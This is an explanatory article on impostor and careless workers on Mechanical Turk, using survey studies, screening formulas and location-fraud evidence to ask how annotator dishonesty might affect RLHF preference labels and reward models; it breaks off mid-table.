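# Impostor workers on Mechanical Turk and dishonest annotators in RLHF preference data

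## What are impostor workers and preference labels?

An impostor worker is someone who falsely claims an identity, a trait or a skill in order to get paid work. Social scientists encountered the problem on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did small tasks for small payments and where researchers could recruit study participants cheaply. For example, a researcher who wanted to survey military veterans would ask workers whether they were veterans and pay the ones who said yes. Many workers who were not veterans claimed to be.

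A preference label records which of two answers from an AI model a person judged better. AI companies gather these labels in bulk for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly with a second model that predicts human judgments. The labels come from annotators, who label, rate or write training data for pay, usually from home and often through an intermediary. This work resembles work on Mechanical Turk, and in one influential case the annotators were Mechanical Turk workers.

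### How Mechanical Turk worked

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 and named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a chess master hidden inside. A worker browsed a list, accepted a task, finished it before a timer ran out and submitted the result. The requester, the person or organisation that posted the task, then had 30 days to approve or reject the result, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*. *Inside the Turk* (Paolacci and Chandler, 2014) reported that most tasks took minutes and paid cents, and put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, most of them in the United States and India.

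Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were not paid for rejected work. The *Participation Agreement* required requesters to have good cause for rejecting work, but Amazon declined to settle disputes, and requesters owned the work as soon as it was done. Rejections could also keep a worker from future tasks, because requesters could exclude anyone whose ratio of approved to submitted tasks was too low. Workers therefore had strong reasons to look careful. They had weaker reasons to be truthful about themselves, because requesters could not see a worker's age the way they could see a skipped question.

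Requesters controlled access through qualifications, conditions that a worker had to meet before accepting a task. Amazon awarded the Masters qualification using statistical models of approval rates, time on the site and variety of work, and workers could not apply for it. Requesters could also create their own qualifications, for instance for everyone who had given a certain answer in an earlier study. Premium Qualifications were based on workers' answers to profile questions about themselves. Amazon Mechanical Turk republished those questions from time to time, and workers could gain new qualifications by changing their answers. Many researchers began their surveys with a screener, a question whose answer decides whether the worker may do the paid task. Requesters who used screeners or Premium Qualifications relied on workers to answer truthfully.

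Amazon required US workers to give a name, a tax status and a permanent address before they could take any task, and an automated identity check could permanently bar them. Amazon Mechanical Turk warned on its blog that it might close the account of a worker who gave a false location and failed to correct it. These measures did not establish a worker's occupation, diagnosis or voting choices. In the *Participation Agreement*, Amazon disclaimed responsibility for screening workers.

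Researchers were at first fairly relaxed about workers' honesty. Paolacci and Chandler judged that workers appeared truthful: the locations they reported usually matched their internet addresses, and they gave the same age and gender when asked again six months later. The repeated answers are weaker evidence than they look, because a worker can repeat a false age as easily as a true one. Paolacci and Chandler also cautioned that workers respond to incentives to cheat. A well-paid study open only to certain people creates such an incentive.

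Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026 and then announced that it would shut the site permanently on 30 September. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific are among the rivals now recruiting people to train models, according to The Next Web (*Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). On the eve of the closure, Schlosser reported nostalgia and anxiety on the workers' forums (*‘Losing a piece of my life’*, 2026). Kauffman, a former full-time worker on the site, listed AI training among the jobs it had offered, along with surveys and content moderation (*Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, 2026). Research on the site's workers is now useful mainly for making predictions about the markets that took over the work.

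### How preference labels train a reward model

Suppose an annotator reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks A. That choice becomes one row in a dataset: the question, the winning answer and the losing answer. Developers then train a reward model, a network that takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score. The scores mean nothing in themselves. They acquire a meaning through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

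P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73 per cent, so the reward model predicts that 73 out of 100 annotators would choose A. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same prediction, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

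During training, the developers compare these predictions with the labels. For each row they compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty, so a label for B pulls the two scores closer together, whether the annotator meant it, guessed or misread the question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this penalty to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In the last step they let the language model write answers to new prompts, scored each one with the reward model, and adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a further penalty for moving too far from its starting version. The reward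 model scores these answers in place of annotators, and whatever it has learned from their mistakes affects every score.

The formula describes real choices quite well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2022 Anthropic paper on the same method, Bai, Jones and colleagues checked the formula's predictions against held-out labels. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons gave probabilities very close to the observed frequencies, and models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly underconfident. The check shows that the scores track what crowdworkers chose, but it can't show whether they chose well.

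Two details increase the influence of a single annotator. Bai and colleagues let workers say how strongly they preferred an answer, discarded comparisons at the weakest setting, and gave the rest equal weight, so a hasty choice counted as much as a careful one. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time and broke each ranking into pairs. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so one careless ranking could add 36 labels to the data, and the formula does not account for which annotator made them.

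### Four ways for a paid label to go wrong

Complaints about "bad annotators" usually run together four kinds of conduct, which have different causes and call for different checks.

An impostor lies about who they are but may still do the work conscientiously. Someone who falsely claims to be a nurse can read two answers about drug doses closely and choose, in good faith, the one that sounds more professional. An attention check, a question that anyone who reads it will answer correctly, would not catch this person. The amount of harm depends on whether the claimed trait is relevant to the judgment. Being a nurse is plainly relevant to judging answers about drug doses, but it may hardly matter for choosing the funnier of two limericks.

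A low-effort annotator may be honest about who they are but careless in their work, and payment by the task gives everyone some reason to hurry. Choosing answers at random adds noise to the data. Habits such as always picking the longer answer are just as quick, but they push the reward model in a definite direction.

A saboteur deliberately gives the answer they think is wrong. This takes effort, because they have to work out which answer is better before they can avoid it. Which answer is wrong depends on the question. Bai and colleagues ran a second task, called red-teaming, in which workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and had to pick the *more harmful* of two responses, so choosing that response was correct. A worker who confused the two tasks would have produced the same labels as a saboteur without meaning any harm.

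The last case is the worker who hands the job to another person or to a program. Amazon's rules for Mechanical Turk prohibited both. If another person does the work, the deception is again about identity, but it is harder to see than an ordinary false claim because the account belongs to a real person who passed the identity check. This happens through account trading, the sale, rental or sharing of verified accounts. The substitute may even be the better annotator. If a program does the work, the account holder has withheld the effort that the requester paid for, and the label no longer records a human preference. In either case, the motive is normally money, not a wish to spoil the data.

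One person can fit several of these descriptions, and the lines between them aren't sharp. A worker who clicks through a screener at random will sometimes claim a trait by accident, which looks like a lie to the requester. Honest disagreement is a separate thing, but it can be hard to distinguish from any of these behaviors in a table of labels.

### Who labelled the data in 2022

Bai and colleagues collected RLHF preference data on Mechanical Turk. They invited US-based workers with the Masters qualification to hold conversations with Anthropic's models and, at each turn, choose between two responses. They had also tried the general and international workforces and found the quality considerably lower, though they judged this from spot-checks rather than a systematic study. About 20 workers supplied about 80 per cent of the data, and the researchers assessed those workers by reading their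 conversations for sophistication and variety. They assumed that people who write well also judge responses well, and did not filter workers by the quality of their labels.

The workers who passed joined a Slack channel and heard from the researchers daily. This select group grew to about 30, half from Mechanical Turk and half from the freelancing site Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers produced 80 to 85 per cent of the group's comparisons in a typical week, partly because they were paid by the task, which rewarded quicker conversations. The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, where it was easy to pay by the hour.

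OpenAI screened its annotators before they started work. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits and manages annotators for AI developers). Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also replied to sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded each reply from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about. The researchers aimed for 75 per cent agreement on the flagging and ranking and a grade of 6 on the written replies, but these were soft cut-offs, and they made the final choice subjectively.

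Most of that process tests performance, so an impostor has little to gain by lying, provided the same person takes the test and later does the work. But the question about cultural groups asked for a self-assessment, because OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. OpenAI used the answers in selection, which makes the question a screener, and applicants could give whatever answer would help them get selected, as workers can on Mechanical Turk.

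Later writers often garble the agreement rates from the two papers. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, give 76 per cent for OpenAI's annotators and describe 63 per cent as agreement among Anthropic's. The original figures measure different things:

| Who agreed with whom | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's screened labellers, with one another | 72.6% (±1.5) | Ouyang and colleagues |
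| OpenAI's unscreened labellers, who supplied no training data, with one another | 77.3% (±1.3) | Ouyang and colleagues |
| OpenAI researchers with one another, on an earlier summarisation project | 73% (±4) | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers, on about 320 comparisons | about 63% | Bai and colleagues |

The unscreened labellers came from the same vendors as the screened ones and agreed with one another more. This counts against the idea that screening raises agreement, but it does not prove that the screening was useless. OpenAI selected for sensitivity to offensive content across different groups, and people chosen for that might well find more to disagree about.

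Anthropic's 63 per cent agreement is harder to interpret. Two people guessing at random between two answers agree half the time, so the figure is 13 percentage points above chance. Careful workers with different tastes from the researchers' could produce it, but so could workers who guessed on about a third of the items and agreed with the researchers 70 per cent of the time on the ones they read.

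There is better evidence that the labels carried a real signal. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on. Widespread random clicking would have pulled both figures towards 50 per cent. At Anthropic, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if training on many people's labels averages out some individual error. Neither result shows whether the annotators were who they claimed to be.

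### Who supplies the labels now

Since then, preference labels have come from a wider mix of sources, including models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments but kept human labels for helpfulness. Unpaid users also contribute labels. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a ChatGPT screen where users pick the better of two responses, and they presume that OpenAI trains reward models on these choices. These users aren't screened and have no payment to lose.

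Anthropic still uses paid annotators. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that the data for its 2025 Claude 4 models came partly from data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. The system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8, the document that accompanies the release, includes a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an archive entry on company policies, quotes that section as saying that Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

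Many of the people on such platforms differ greatly from the Mechanical Turk workforce of 2014. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the journalist Tara Milutis described how Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 supply programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to OpenAI, Meta and others, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Workers can gain far more by lying about themselves at those rates than they could in a survey that paid cents. The buyer also has more reason to check, and a credential is easier to check than a mood or a political opinion. Paolacci and Chandler reported that higher pay on Mechanical Turk improved performance on tasks with a factual answer but was unrelated to quality on tasks that asked for a subjective response. Choosing the better of two answers can be either kind of task, depending on the question, so higher pay might not always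 improve preference labels. These differences leave open whether the rates of misrepresentation that researchers measured on Mechanical Turk, the causes they found and the remedies that worked there predict what happens among people who label preferences.

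## How common was misrepresentation on Mechanical Turk?

There is good evidence that most Mechanical Turk workers told the truth about themselves most of the time, and also that most of the participants in some paid studies were impostors. Both can be true because the people who got into a particular study can differ from the site's workers as a whole.

### Asking the same workers twice

Counting impostors requires knowing the truth about them, and on an anonymous site the best substitute for the truth is usually an earlier answer. In *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017) first surveyed a panel of 1,108 workers about themselves, when the workers had nothing to gain by lying. The workers then answered screening questions for paid studies, each open only to people with a certain trait. The researchers counted workers as impostors if they claimed a trait at the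 screener that contradicted their survey answers.

Wessling and colleagues studied misrepresentation of traits relating to pets, kayaks, age, a Catholic upbringing and gender. Impostors made up between 24 and 83 per cent of the paid respondents, depending on the study. When there was no screener, only 0 to 4 per cent of answers were inconsistent with the respondents' earlier answers.

The low figure without a screener matters because answers can change for innocent reasons, such as buying a kayak, losing a dog or clicking the wrong box. Those changes should occur with or without a screener, and whether someone had a Catholic upbringing can't change between two surveys. The design can't rule out that some workers lied in the first survey, where they had no obvious reason to, and told the truth in the second. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, which cites the same range, sensibly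 calls these respondents "probable imposters".

Hydock (2017), in *Assessing and overcoming participant dishonesty in online data collection*, used a similar method and got much lower figures. Hydock posted a seven-minute survey that paid 50 cents and had "WOMEN ONLY" in the title, then checked respondents against a database of about 45,000 workers from earlier studies. The database held records for 240 of the 298 people who completed the survey, and 31 of those 240 (12.9 per cent) had previously said they were men. In a second experiment, for people over 35, 13 of the 124 with records (10.5 per cent) had previously given a younger age.

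For comparison, Hydock ran a version where workers first answered a dozen questions for ten cents. They knew some of them would qualify for a better-paid survey, but not which question determined who qualified. Only 4 of 208 participants in the women's survey (1.9 per cent) contradicted their records, and none of the 138 in the survey for over-35s did.

Some of the people Hydock counted were hardly impostors. Nine of the 31 men openly gave their gender as male at the end of the survey, and 8 of the 13 younger workers gave their real age. They had either missed the notice or ignored it. Without them, the shares drop to 9.2 and 4.0 per cent. However, the age count may be too low, because Hydock had no records for 76 of the 200 people in that survey, and newcomers may lie more than workers with a history. The samples are also small, and Hydock ran the two versions one after the other instead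 of assigning workers to them at random, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

A very similar test produced a far higher figure. Litman reported in *Are MTurk Workers Who They Say They Are?* that 44 per cent of the people who entered a study "for men only" had consistently described themselves as female before. This figure calls for some caution, because the post doesn't give the number of participants and appeared on the blog of CloudResearch, a company that offers researchers its own screening system. A plausible reason for the gap is that Hydock warned workers, once they had accepted the task, that they risked rejection if their past answers contradicted the requirement, which may have discouraged many of them from continuing.

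When workers had no incentive to misrepresent themselves, they rarely changed their answers to demographic questions. Litman cites data on more than 80,000 workers in which gender was 98.9 per cent consistent across studies, race 98.2 per cent and birth year 96.2 per cent. In Hydock's database, about 1 per cent of answers on age or gender did not match the worker's first answer.

### Why rare groups fill with impostors

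Suppose 10,000 workers see an advertisement for a study of people with a rare trait, and 200 of them have it. All 200 enter, and 490 of the other 9,800 (5 per cent) enter by falsely claiming the trait. The study now has 690 participants, and 71 per cent of them are impostors, even though only one in twenty ineligible workers lied.

In general, let p be the share of workers who are eligible, and suppose that ineligible workers enter at d times the rate of eligible ones. The impostor share s is then

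s = (1 − p)d / (p + (1 − p)d)

In the example, p is 2 per cent and d is 5 per cent. If half of all workers had the trait and d stayed at 5 per cent, the impostor share would be under 5 per cent. Workers are equally honest in both cases, but the impostor share is higher when the trait is rare because there are far fewer real members. In the subtitle of *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) give the same result, that most prescreening responses are honest but most study participants are impostors.

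The formula also works backwards. A researcher who knows s and p can solve for d:

d = [s / (1 − s)] × [p / (1 − p)]

Unlike the raw impostor shares, d can be compared between studies of common and rare traits. The kayak study by Wessling and colleagues gives a d of about 0.37, and their age study about 0.11. For Hydock, one can estimate p from the ten-cent survey, where 301 of 582 workers qualified as women and 193 of 700 as over 35. Litman gives no value for p, so the figure below assumes that half of the workers were men. The last column gives d / (1 + d), the value of p below which impostors outnumber real members.

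| Who the study was for | Source | d | Impostors are the majority if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Litman | 0.79 | 44% |
| Kayak owners | Wessling and colleagues | 0.37 | 27% |
| Women | Hydock | 0.16 | 14% |
| An age group | Wessling and colleagues | 0.11 | 10% |
| People over 35 | Hydock | 0.04 | 4% |

The estimates of d differ by a factor of nearly twenty, so there is no single rate of lying on Mechanical Turk to apply to another market. The rate presumably depends on the pay, the risk of getting caught and how harmless the lie seems, as falsely claiming to own a kayak may. But even the low values are a problem for anyone recruiting people with a rare trait. At the kayak study's d, if 7 per cent of workers had the trait, 83 per cent of the sample would be impostors, which is the top of the range that Wessling and colleagues found.

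The "deceivers" column in that paper's results table gives s / (1 − p), the impostor share divided by the share of workers who were ineligible. It is easy to misread as the rate at which ineligible workers lied. The ratio reaches 100 per cent when ineligible workers enter as freely as eligible ones, but for any lower rate of lying above zero, it is far higher than that rate. In the example with 10,000 workers, the ratio is 72 per cent, although only 5 per cent of the ineligible workers lied. Quoting the column as the proportion of dishonest workers on the site will make the workforce look much worse than it was.

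Because d compares two rates of entry, it isn't strictly the probability of lying either. Entry depends on who notices the task and finds it appealing, as well as on who is willing to lie. Women may be more likely than men to click on a survey for women, which would make d lower than the share of men who would lie if they saw the screener. That share equals d only if everyone sees the screener and every eligible worker passes it.

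Honest mistakes can contaminate a sample just as lies do. If 2 per cent of workers have a trait and 1 per cent of the others tick the box by accident, about a third of those who qualify won't have the trait. A researcher who removes every motive to lie can therefore still get a contaminated sample, unless they ask more than once or check the claim some other way.

The same arithmetic applies outside surveys. A data vendor that wants English-speaking adults to compare chatbot answers can tolerate some lying, because most applicants qualify. If it wants cardiologists, p is tiny, and even a small d is enough to fill the project with impostors if the vendor takes applicants at their word. Whether this happens depends on how well the vendor checks their claims.

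### How workers learned which answer paid

Across four studies, Chandler and Paolacci found that a substantial number of workers misrepresented characteristics such as demographics and product ownership. Workers can only lie usefully if they know what the requester is looking for, but the studies suggest that keeping this secret is difficult, because workers could learn of the requirement in three ways.

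Some studies stated their eligibility requirements, as Hydock's advertisements did. In others, workers inferred the requirements from being turned away. Someone who is rejected immediately after saying they have no children can guess why, and if the study lets them start again, they can give the other answer. Workers also drew on experience with similar studies. A person who has seen many consumer surveys knows that owning the product usually qualifies them, and can claim to own it the first time without any hint from the requester.

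*Assessing Diabetes-Relevant Data Provided by Undergraduate and Crowdsourced Web-Based Survey Participants* reports that nearly a third of the responses to a Mechanical Turk survey of people with diabetes came from duplicate IP addresses. The researchers had allowed duplicates in case two people in one household had diabetes. But the duplicates arrived within seconds of each other, and the researchers concluded that workers were most likely trying repeatedly to get past the qualifications page. They had not expected anyone to lie about having diabetes for a 25-minute survey that paid 25 cents.

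The third route is the most troublesome for a requester because workers bring experience from earlier studies, and no single study's design can prevent that. The same would be true of annotators who have applied to several AI projects and have a good idea of which backgrounds get accepted.

### Workers who hid their location

Many requesters restricted their tasks to workers in the United States. Such tasks tended to pay well by the standards of poorer countries, so workers elsewhere had a reason to pretend to be in the United States. In the summer of 2018, several researchers suddenly found many nonsensical answers in their data. Many suspected that the answers came from bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically. Researchers soon traced the problem to people abroad who were connecting through a virtual private server (VPS), a rented computer whose address the survey site records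 instead of the worker's own.

In *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) re-examined 37 studies that three of them had run since 2013. The 24,610 respondents were all supposedly in the United States, and all had approval rates of at least 95 per cent. In summer and autumn 2018, about 20 per cent of respondents had either used a virtual private server (VPS) or connected from abroad. The figure was already over 15 per cent in April 2015, so the problem was older than researchers had realised.

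The hidden workers' locations are hard to determine. Among respondents with foreign addresses, the largest groups were in Venezuela (about 18 per cent) and India (about 12 per cent), but these respondents had not hidden their location. TurkPrime, a service that researchers used to run studies on the site, asked respondents to name the eggplant in a picture. A little over half of the suspicious VPS users called it a "brinjal", the usual word in Indian English.

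Kennedy and colleagues list three ways a worker could get around Amazon's checks on US residence: have a friend or relative open the account, open it while visiting the country, or buy one from a US resident, which is known as account trading. They also checked whether a few people with many accounts could be responsible, but the timing and internet providers suggested that many separate people were involved.

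Using a VPS doesn't prove that someone is abroad, because some Americans use one for privacy. Kennedy and colleagues therefore ran a survey in August 2018 to see whether the suspicious respondents answered differently. Of the 576 people who finished, 96 (16.7 per cent) had used a VPS or a foreign IP address. Nine more had IP addresses whose status was uncertain, and the table leaves them out.

| | No sign of a false location (471 people) | VPS (71) | Foreign address, no VPS (25) |
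|---|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one of five quality checks | 2.8% | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Correct answers to four questions on US politics | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Average time on those four questions | 30 seconds | 135 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Correlation between party and ideology | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The suspicious respondents did almost as well as the others on the politics questions, but took 2.5 to 4.5 times as long. Kennedy and colleagues infer that many looked up the answers, which is what people trying to pass as American would do. The answers in the last row are harder to fake. Americans who call themselves conservative mostly say they are Republicans, and a person who doesn't know this, or isn't paying attention, will give combinations that few Americans would.

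The VPS users also failed the quality checks about as often as people with openly foreign IP addresses, which counts against the idea that most of them were privacy-minded Americans. Still, about three-quarters of the VPS users passed every check. Either the checks missed many impostors or many of these users were legitimate, and the data don't show which.

These respondents also changed the results. In an experiment within the survey, people judged characters in short stories, and Kennedy and colleagues compared the effects of nine variations in the stories. Where two effects differed by one point among the unsuspicious respondents, they differed by about 0.28 points among the suspicious ones and 0.87 points in the full sample. Including the suspicious respondents therefore shrank the differences by 13 per cent, roughly what would happen if one-sixth of the sample barely reacted to the variations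 and the rest reacted normally. In this experiment, the respondents who faked their location mostly added noise.

*The micro-task market for lemons* (Ahler, Roush and Sood, 2021) found much the same in a survey of 2,000 responses from the same month. Sixteen per cent came from IP addresses on public blacklists, which often belong to services that hide a user's location. About 6 per cent came from abroad, a third of those from Venezuela, and about 5 per cent shared an IP address with another response. These groups overlap, and together with a few responses whose addresses were missing, they made up around 20 per cent of the sample. Everyone who was asked to prove they were human passed the test, so bots don't seem to have been the problem.

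All of these workers had approval rates of at least 95 per cent, but Ahler and colleagues explain that this meant little. A requester who wrongly rejected someone could get bad reviews on Turkopticon, a site where workers rated requesters, while approving a doubtful survey cost only a few cents. Many requesters therefore approved all submissions at once. The site's designers had also expected tasks with correct answers, where requesters can see mistakes. An opinion has no correct answer, so requesters can't tell a false one from a real one. Preference labels often have the same problem.

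The same restriction applied to the workers Anthropic recruited on the site in 2022. That is a reason to wonder whether some were abroad, but it isn't evidence that any were. A worker crudely imitating an American would also have found it harder to keep up the pretense in the conversations Anthropic's researchers read than in a ten-minute survey.

Ahler and colleagues ran two further surveys in 2020 and found that the number of suspicious addresses had fallen by almost half. It was still three to five times higher than on the cheapest commercial survey panels. In one of the 2020 surveys, unreliable respondents reduced the measured effect of an experiment by 28 per cent. Some of them gave false answers for no financial reason.

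### False claims that earned nothing

Ahler and colleagues asked respondents about rare characteristics, such as having an artificial limb or belonging to a gang. No one needed to say yes to get paid. Yet in 2018 more than 9 per cent reported being blind or having impaired vision, nearly three times the national rate, and 5.5 per cent reported being deaf, 14.5 times the national rate. The researchers counted anyone who gave two or more unlikely answers as either inattentive or a probable troll, meaning someone who answers falsely for fun. About 6 per cent of the sample met this definition, and by 2020 the share had roughly tripled.

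If Mechanical Turk workers were deaf at the national rate, about 93 per cent of those claims were false. That figure is probably too high, because the survey question was about hearing impairment, which is broader than deafness. But it illustrates how false claims can make up much of a rare group even when respondents have no incentive to lie. A researcher who believed these answers and invited the respondents who said they were deaf to another study could have recruited very few deaf people.

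In a health survey on Mechanical Turk, 25 per cent of respondents (1,708 of 6,832) said they had an illness that the researchers had made up. *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”* describes these people as possibly dishonest or careless, and their other answers were also less consistent. All of them had completed at least 500 earlier tasks with a 95 per cent success rate. Someone who ticks every box in a list of illnesses, as a low-effort annotator would, is not pretending to be someone else, so the 25 per cent should not be read as the share of workers who were impostors.

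A quarter of workers claimed a non-existent illness, yet 99 per cent gave the same gender every time. Timing may partly explain the difference, since the gender figures come from before the trouble of 2018. The type of question also matters, because people know their gender and are used to being asked for it, whereas a long list of illnesses makes careless clicking more likely. Workers can also give the same false answer every time, so the 1 per cent who were inconsistent are best read as a lower limit on false answers when there is nothing to gain. The 25 per cent figure is best read as a warning that the rate of false answers depends heavily on the question.

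Mechanical Turk workers don't seem to have been unusually dishonest. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* describes an experiment in which workers reported the results of virtual dice rolls that determined their pay. The reported numbers differed from what fair dice would produce, even when the stakes were small. But Hydock notes that participants in laboratories cheat at similar levels, which makes it more likely that people elsewhere would respond to the same incentives in the same way.

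### Impostors in health research

Most of these measurements were made between about 2015 and 2020, on a site that no longer exists. More recent reports come from health researchers, many of whom recruit through social media and patient organisations. *A call for action on imposter participants*, an editorial on research into young people's mental health, states that up to 68 per cent of researchers suspect impostors or fraudulent data in online studies. That figure is the share of researchers who have suspicions, regardless of how many participants each one suspects.

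*Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in Qualitative Research* (Harden, Rodriguez and colleagues, July 2026) describes two US studies. One held focus groups with American Indian, Black and Hispanic or Latino people aged 45 to 74 who were due for colorectal cancer screening. The other asked Black and Latino people with a personal or family history of cancer, along with community leaders, about genetic testing. Both offered a $50 gift card. The researchers recruited participants through hospital patient portals, flyers, volunteer registries, Facebook and X, but not Mechanical Turk.

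In the genetic testing study, more than half of the prospective participants completed the consent process within the same three hours. More than half of that group said they had had cancer, a proportion out of line with earlier enrolments. Some later contradicted themselves, such as by reporting a genetic test in the questionnaire and then denying it in the focus group. At the Los Angeles site of the other study, participants refused to turn on their cameras or showed a black screen, and typed answers about colorectal cancer that matched websites word for word. Other answers looked as if a language model had written them.

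Staff at the South Dakota site caught impostors through a clue that software would have missed. Emails arrived with the phrase "I identify as American Indian", and a tribal member on the staff pointed out that people there normally name their tribe. Like the eggplant, this clue relied on local knowledge that outsiders don't know they lack.

Harden and colleagues don't estimate how many of their applicants were impostors. They say most of their judgments rested on circumstantial evidence and that they could have been wrong about individuals. The one large number they mention comes from an earlier study that recruited through Facebook and Twitter, in which 94.5 per cent of responses to the eligibility screener were fraudulent. The formula makes such a figure less surprising. A public link can reach anyone on the internet, so the eligible share is minute, and very few dishonest people per thousand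 are enough to outnumber the patients. Some of the responses may also have come from bots, which can fill in a form any number of times, so the percentage is a better guide to the forms received than to the honesty of the people who saw the link.

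## Which checks caught impostors on Mechanical Turk?

Most quality checks on Mechanical Turk tested whether workers were paying attention, and impostors usually were. Wessling and colleagues compared 35 impostors with 106 respondents who really qualified, and found no significant difference on any check they tried, including memory checks, the time respondents took, and how well a statistical model fitted their choices. None of the impostors failed the attention checks, compared with 4.7 per cent of the qualified respondents. Average approval ratings were 99.2 per cent for the impostors and 99.1 per cent for the qualified respondents.

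### Why attention checks missed impostors

The sample is too small to show that impostors are more careful than other people. Only five of the qualified respondents failed an attention check, and if five failures fell at random among all 141 people, there would be a 23 per cent chance that none of them fell on an impostor. But attention checks probably miss at least about 92 per cent of impostors, because if more than about 8 per cent failed them, a sample of 35 would very probably include at least one failure.

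Impostors have good reason to read carefully, because if their work is rejected they lose the payment they lied to get. A person who has never owned a kayak can still follow instructions about kayaks and make sensible-looking choices between them. The finding about choices is the most relevant to preference labels, which are also choices.

A larger study, *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021), did find a link between inattention and dishonesty. It tested 1,461 people from Mechanical Turk, from the rival site Prolific, and from CloudResearch, which recruited Mechanical Turk workers but blocked those it considered unreliable. At the end, the researchers offered each person a place in a future study paying up to $15 an hour. That study was open only to people several years older than the age the participant had given at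 the start, so nobody qualified. But 60 per cent of the Mechanical Turk sample, 55 per cent of the CloudResearch sample and 48 per cent of the Prolific sample said they qualified and wanted to take part. Three of the five authors worked for Prolific.

The same people earned a small bonus for each number puzzle they said they had solved, and two of the puzzles had no solution. Of those who passed both attention checks, 35 per cent were honest about both the puzzles and their age, compared with 14 per cent of those who failed at least one check. Removing everyone who failed a check would therefore have made the sample more honest, but about two-thirds of those who remained would still have lied at least once.

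Some of the link probably comes from how the study counted lies. A person who clicked through the final question without reading it could easily have chosen the answer that marked them as an impostor, so Peer and colleagues may have counted many careless people as impostors. Attention checks would catch these people but miss impostors like those in the smaller comparison, who had got through a whole study without giving themselves away.

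*Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* describes a study by Burnette and colleagues in which attention checks also failed to catch many contradictions. Of 2,413 respondents who had passed checks on attention and speed, 1,060 gave inconsistent answers about their gender identity.

### Hiding which answer pays

Requesters had more success when they removed the reason to lie. A disguised screener hides the requirement among other questions. For example, a requester looking for kayak owners can ask which of twenty things a worker owns, so the worker has to guess which one matters. This doesn't detect impostors, and it stops working once they learn the requirement from an earlier rejection or from similar studies, as Chandler and Paolacci found they did. Requesters can make the requirement harder to learn by blocking second attempts and giving no reason for a rejection. But a worker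 who claims to own all twenty things will still qualify.

In a two-step prescreen, the requester pays everyone who completes a short survey about themselves, whatever they answer, and later invites only those with the required trait to the main study. Wessling and colleagues recommended this as the main short-term remedy. For the long term, they suggested that researchers keep a standing panel, continue collecting information about its members, and drop anyone who misrepresents themselves.

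The best evidence that the method works comes from Hydock, who paid people ten cents to take a first survey. Afterwards, fewer than 2 per cent of participants contradicted their earlier records.

The drawback is cost, which rises steeply for rare traits. If the first survey costs c per worker and a share p of workers have the trait, finding each eligible person costs c/p. At ten cents a worker, that is 20 cents when half of workers qualify and $5 when 2 per cent do, not counting pay for the main study. Some invited workers won't reply, which raises the cost further.

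The second step also lets the requester remove honest mistakes. If 98 of 9,800 ineligible workers tick the box by accident in the first survey, asking again in the main study, where the answer no longer affects payment, would leave about one of them, assuming the slips are independent. But a worker who gives the same false answer both times would still pass, for example someone who has worked out that the claim tends to attract invitations.

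### Asking for proof

A requester can ask workers for evidence instead of relying on their answers. When one study asked for a screenshot, all but 33 of almost 900 workers dropped out. Some of the 96 per cent who left would have been honest workers who couldn't produce the image, didn't want to share it, or thought the payment too small for the trouble, so the dropout rate is weak evidence of how many lied. The 33 who stayed may also be unusual in other respects, and screenshots can be edited or borrowed.

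*Detecting Deception and Ensuring Data Integrity* (Kezbers, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much fuller set of identity checks. The researchers recruited through Facebook, not Mechanical Turk, for a four-week smartphone study that paid up to $152. The online application form gave no result until the end and never told applicants why they had failed. Staff then spent one to four minutes on each promising form, comparing it with earlier ones and looking up the address. Applicants who passed spoke with staff by phone, sent a photo of an identity document, and gave their social security number. The researchers paid with physical cards, posted only to addresses they had verified.

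| Stage | Number of people or forms |
|---|---|
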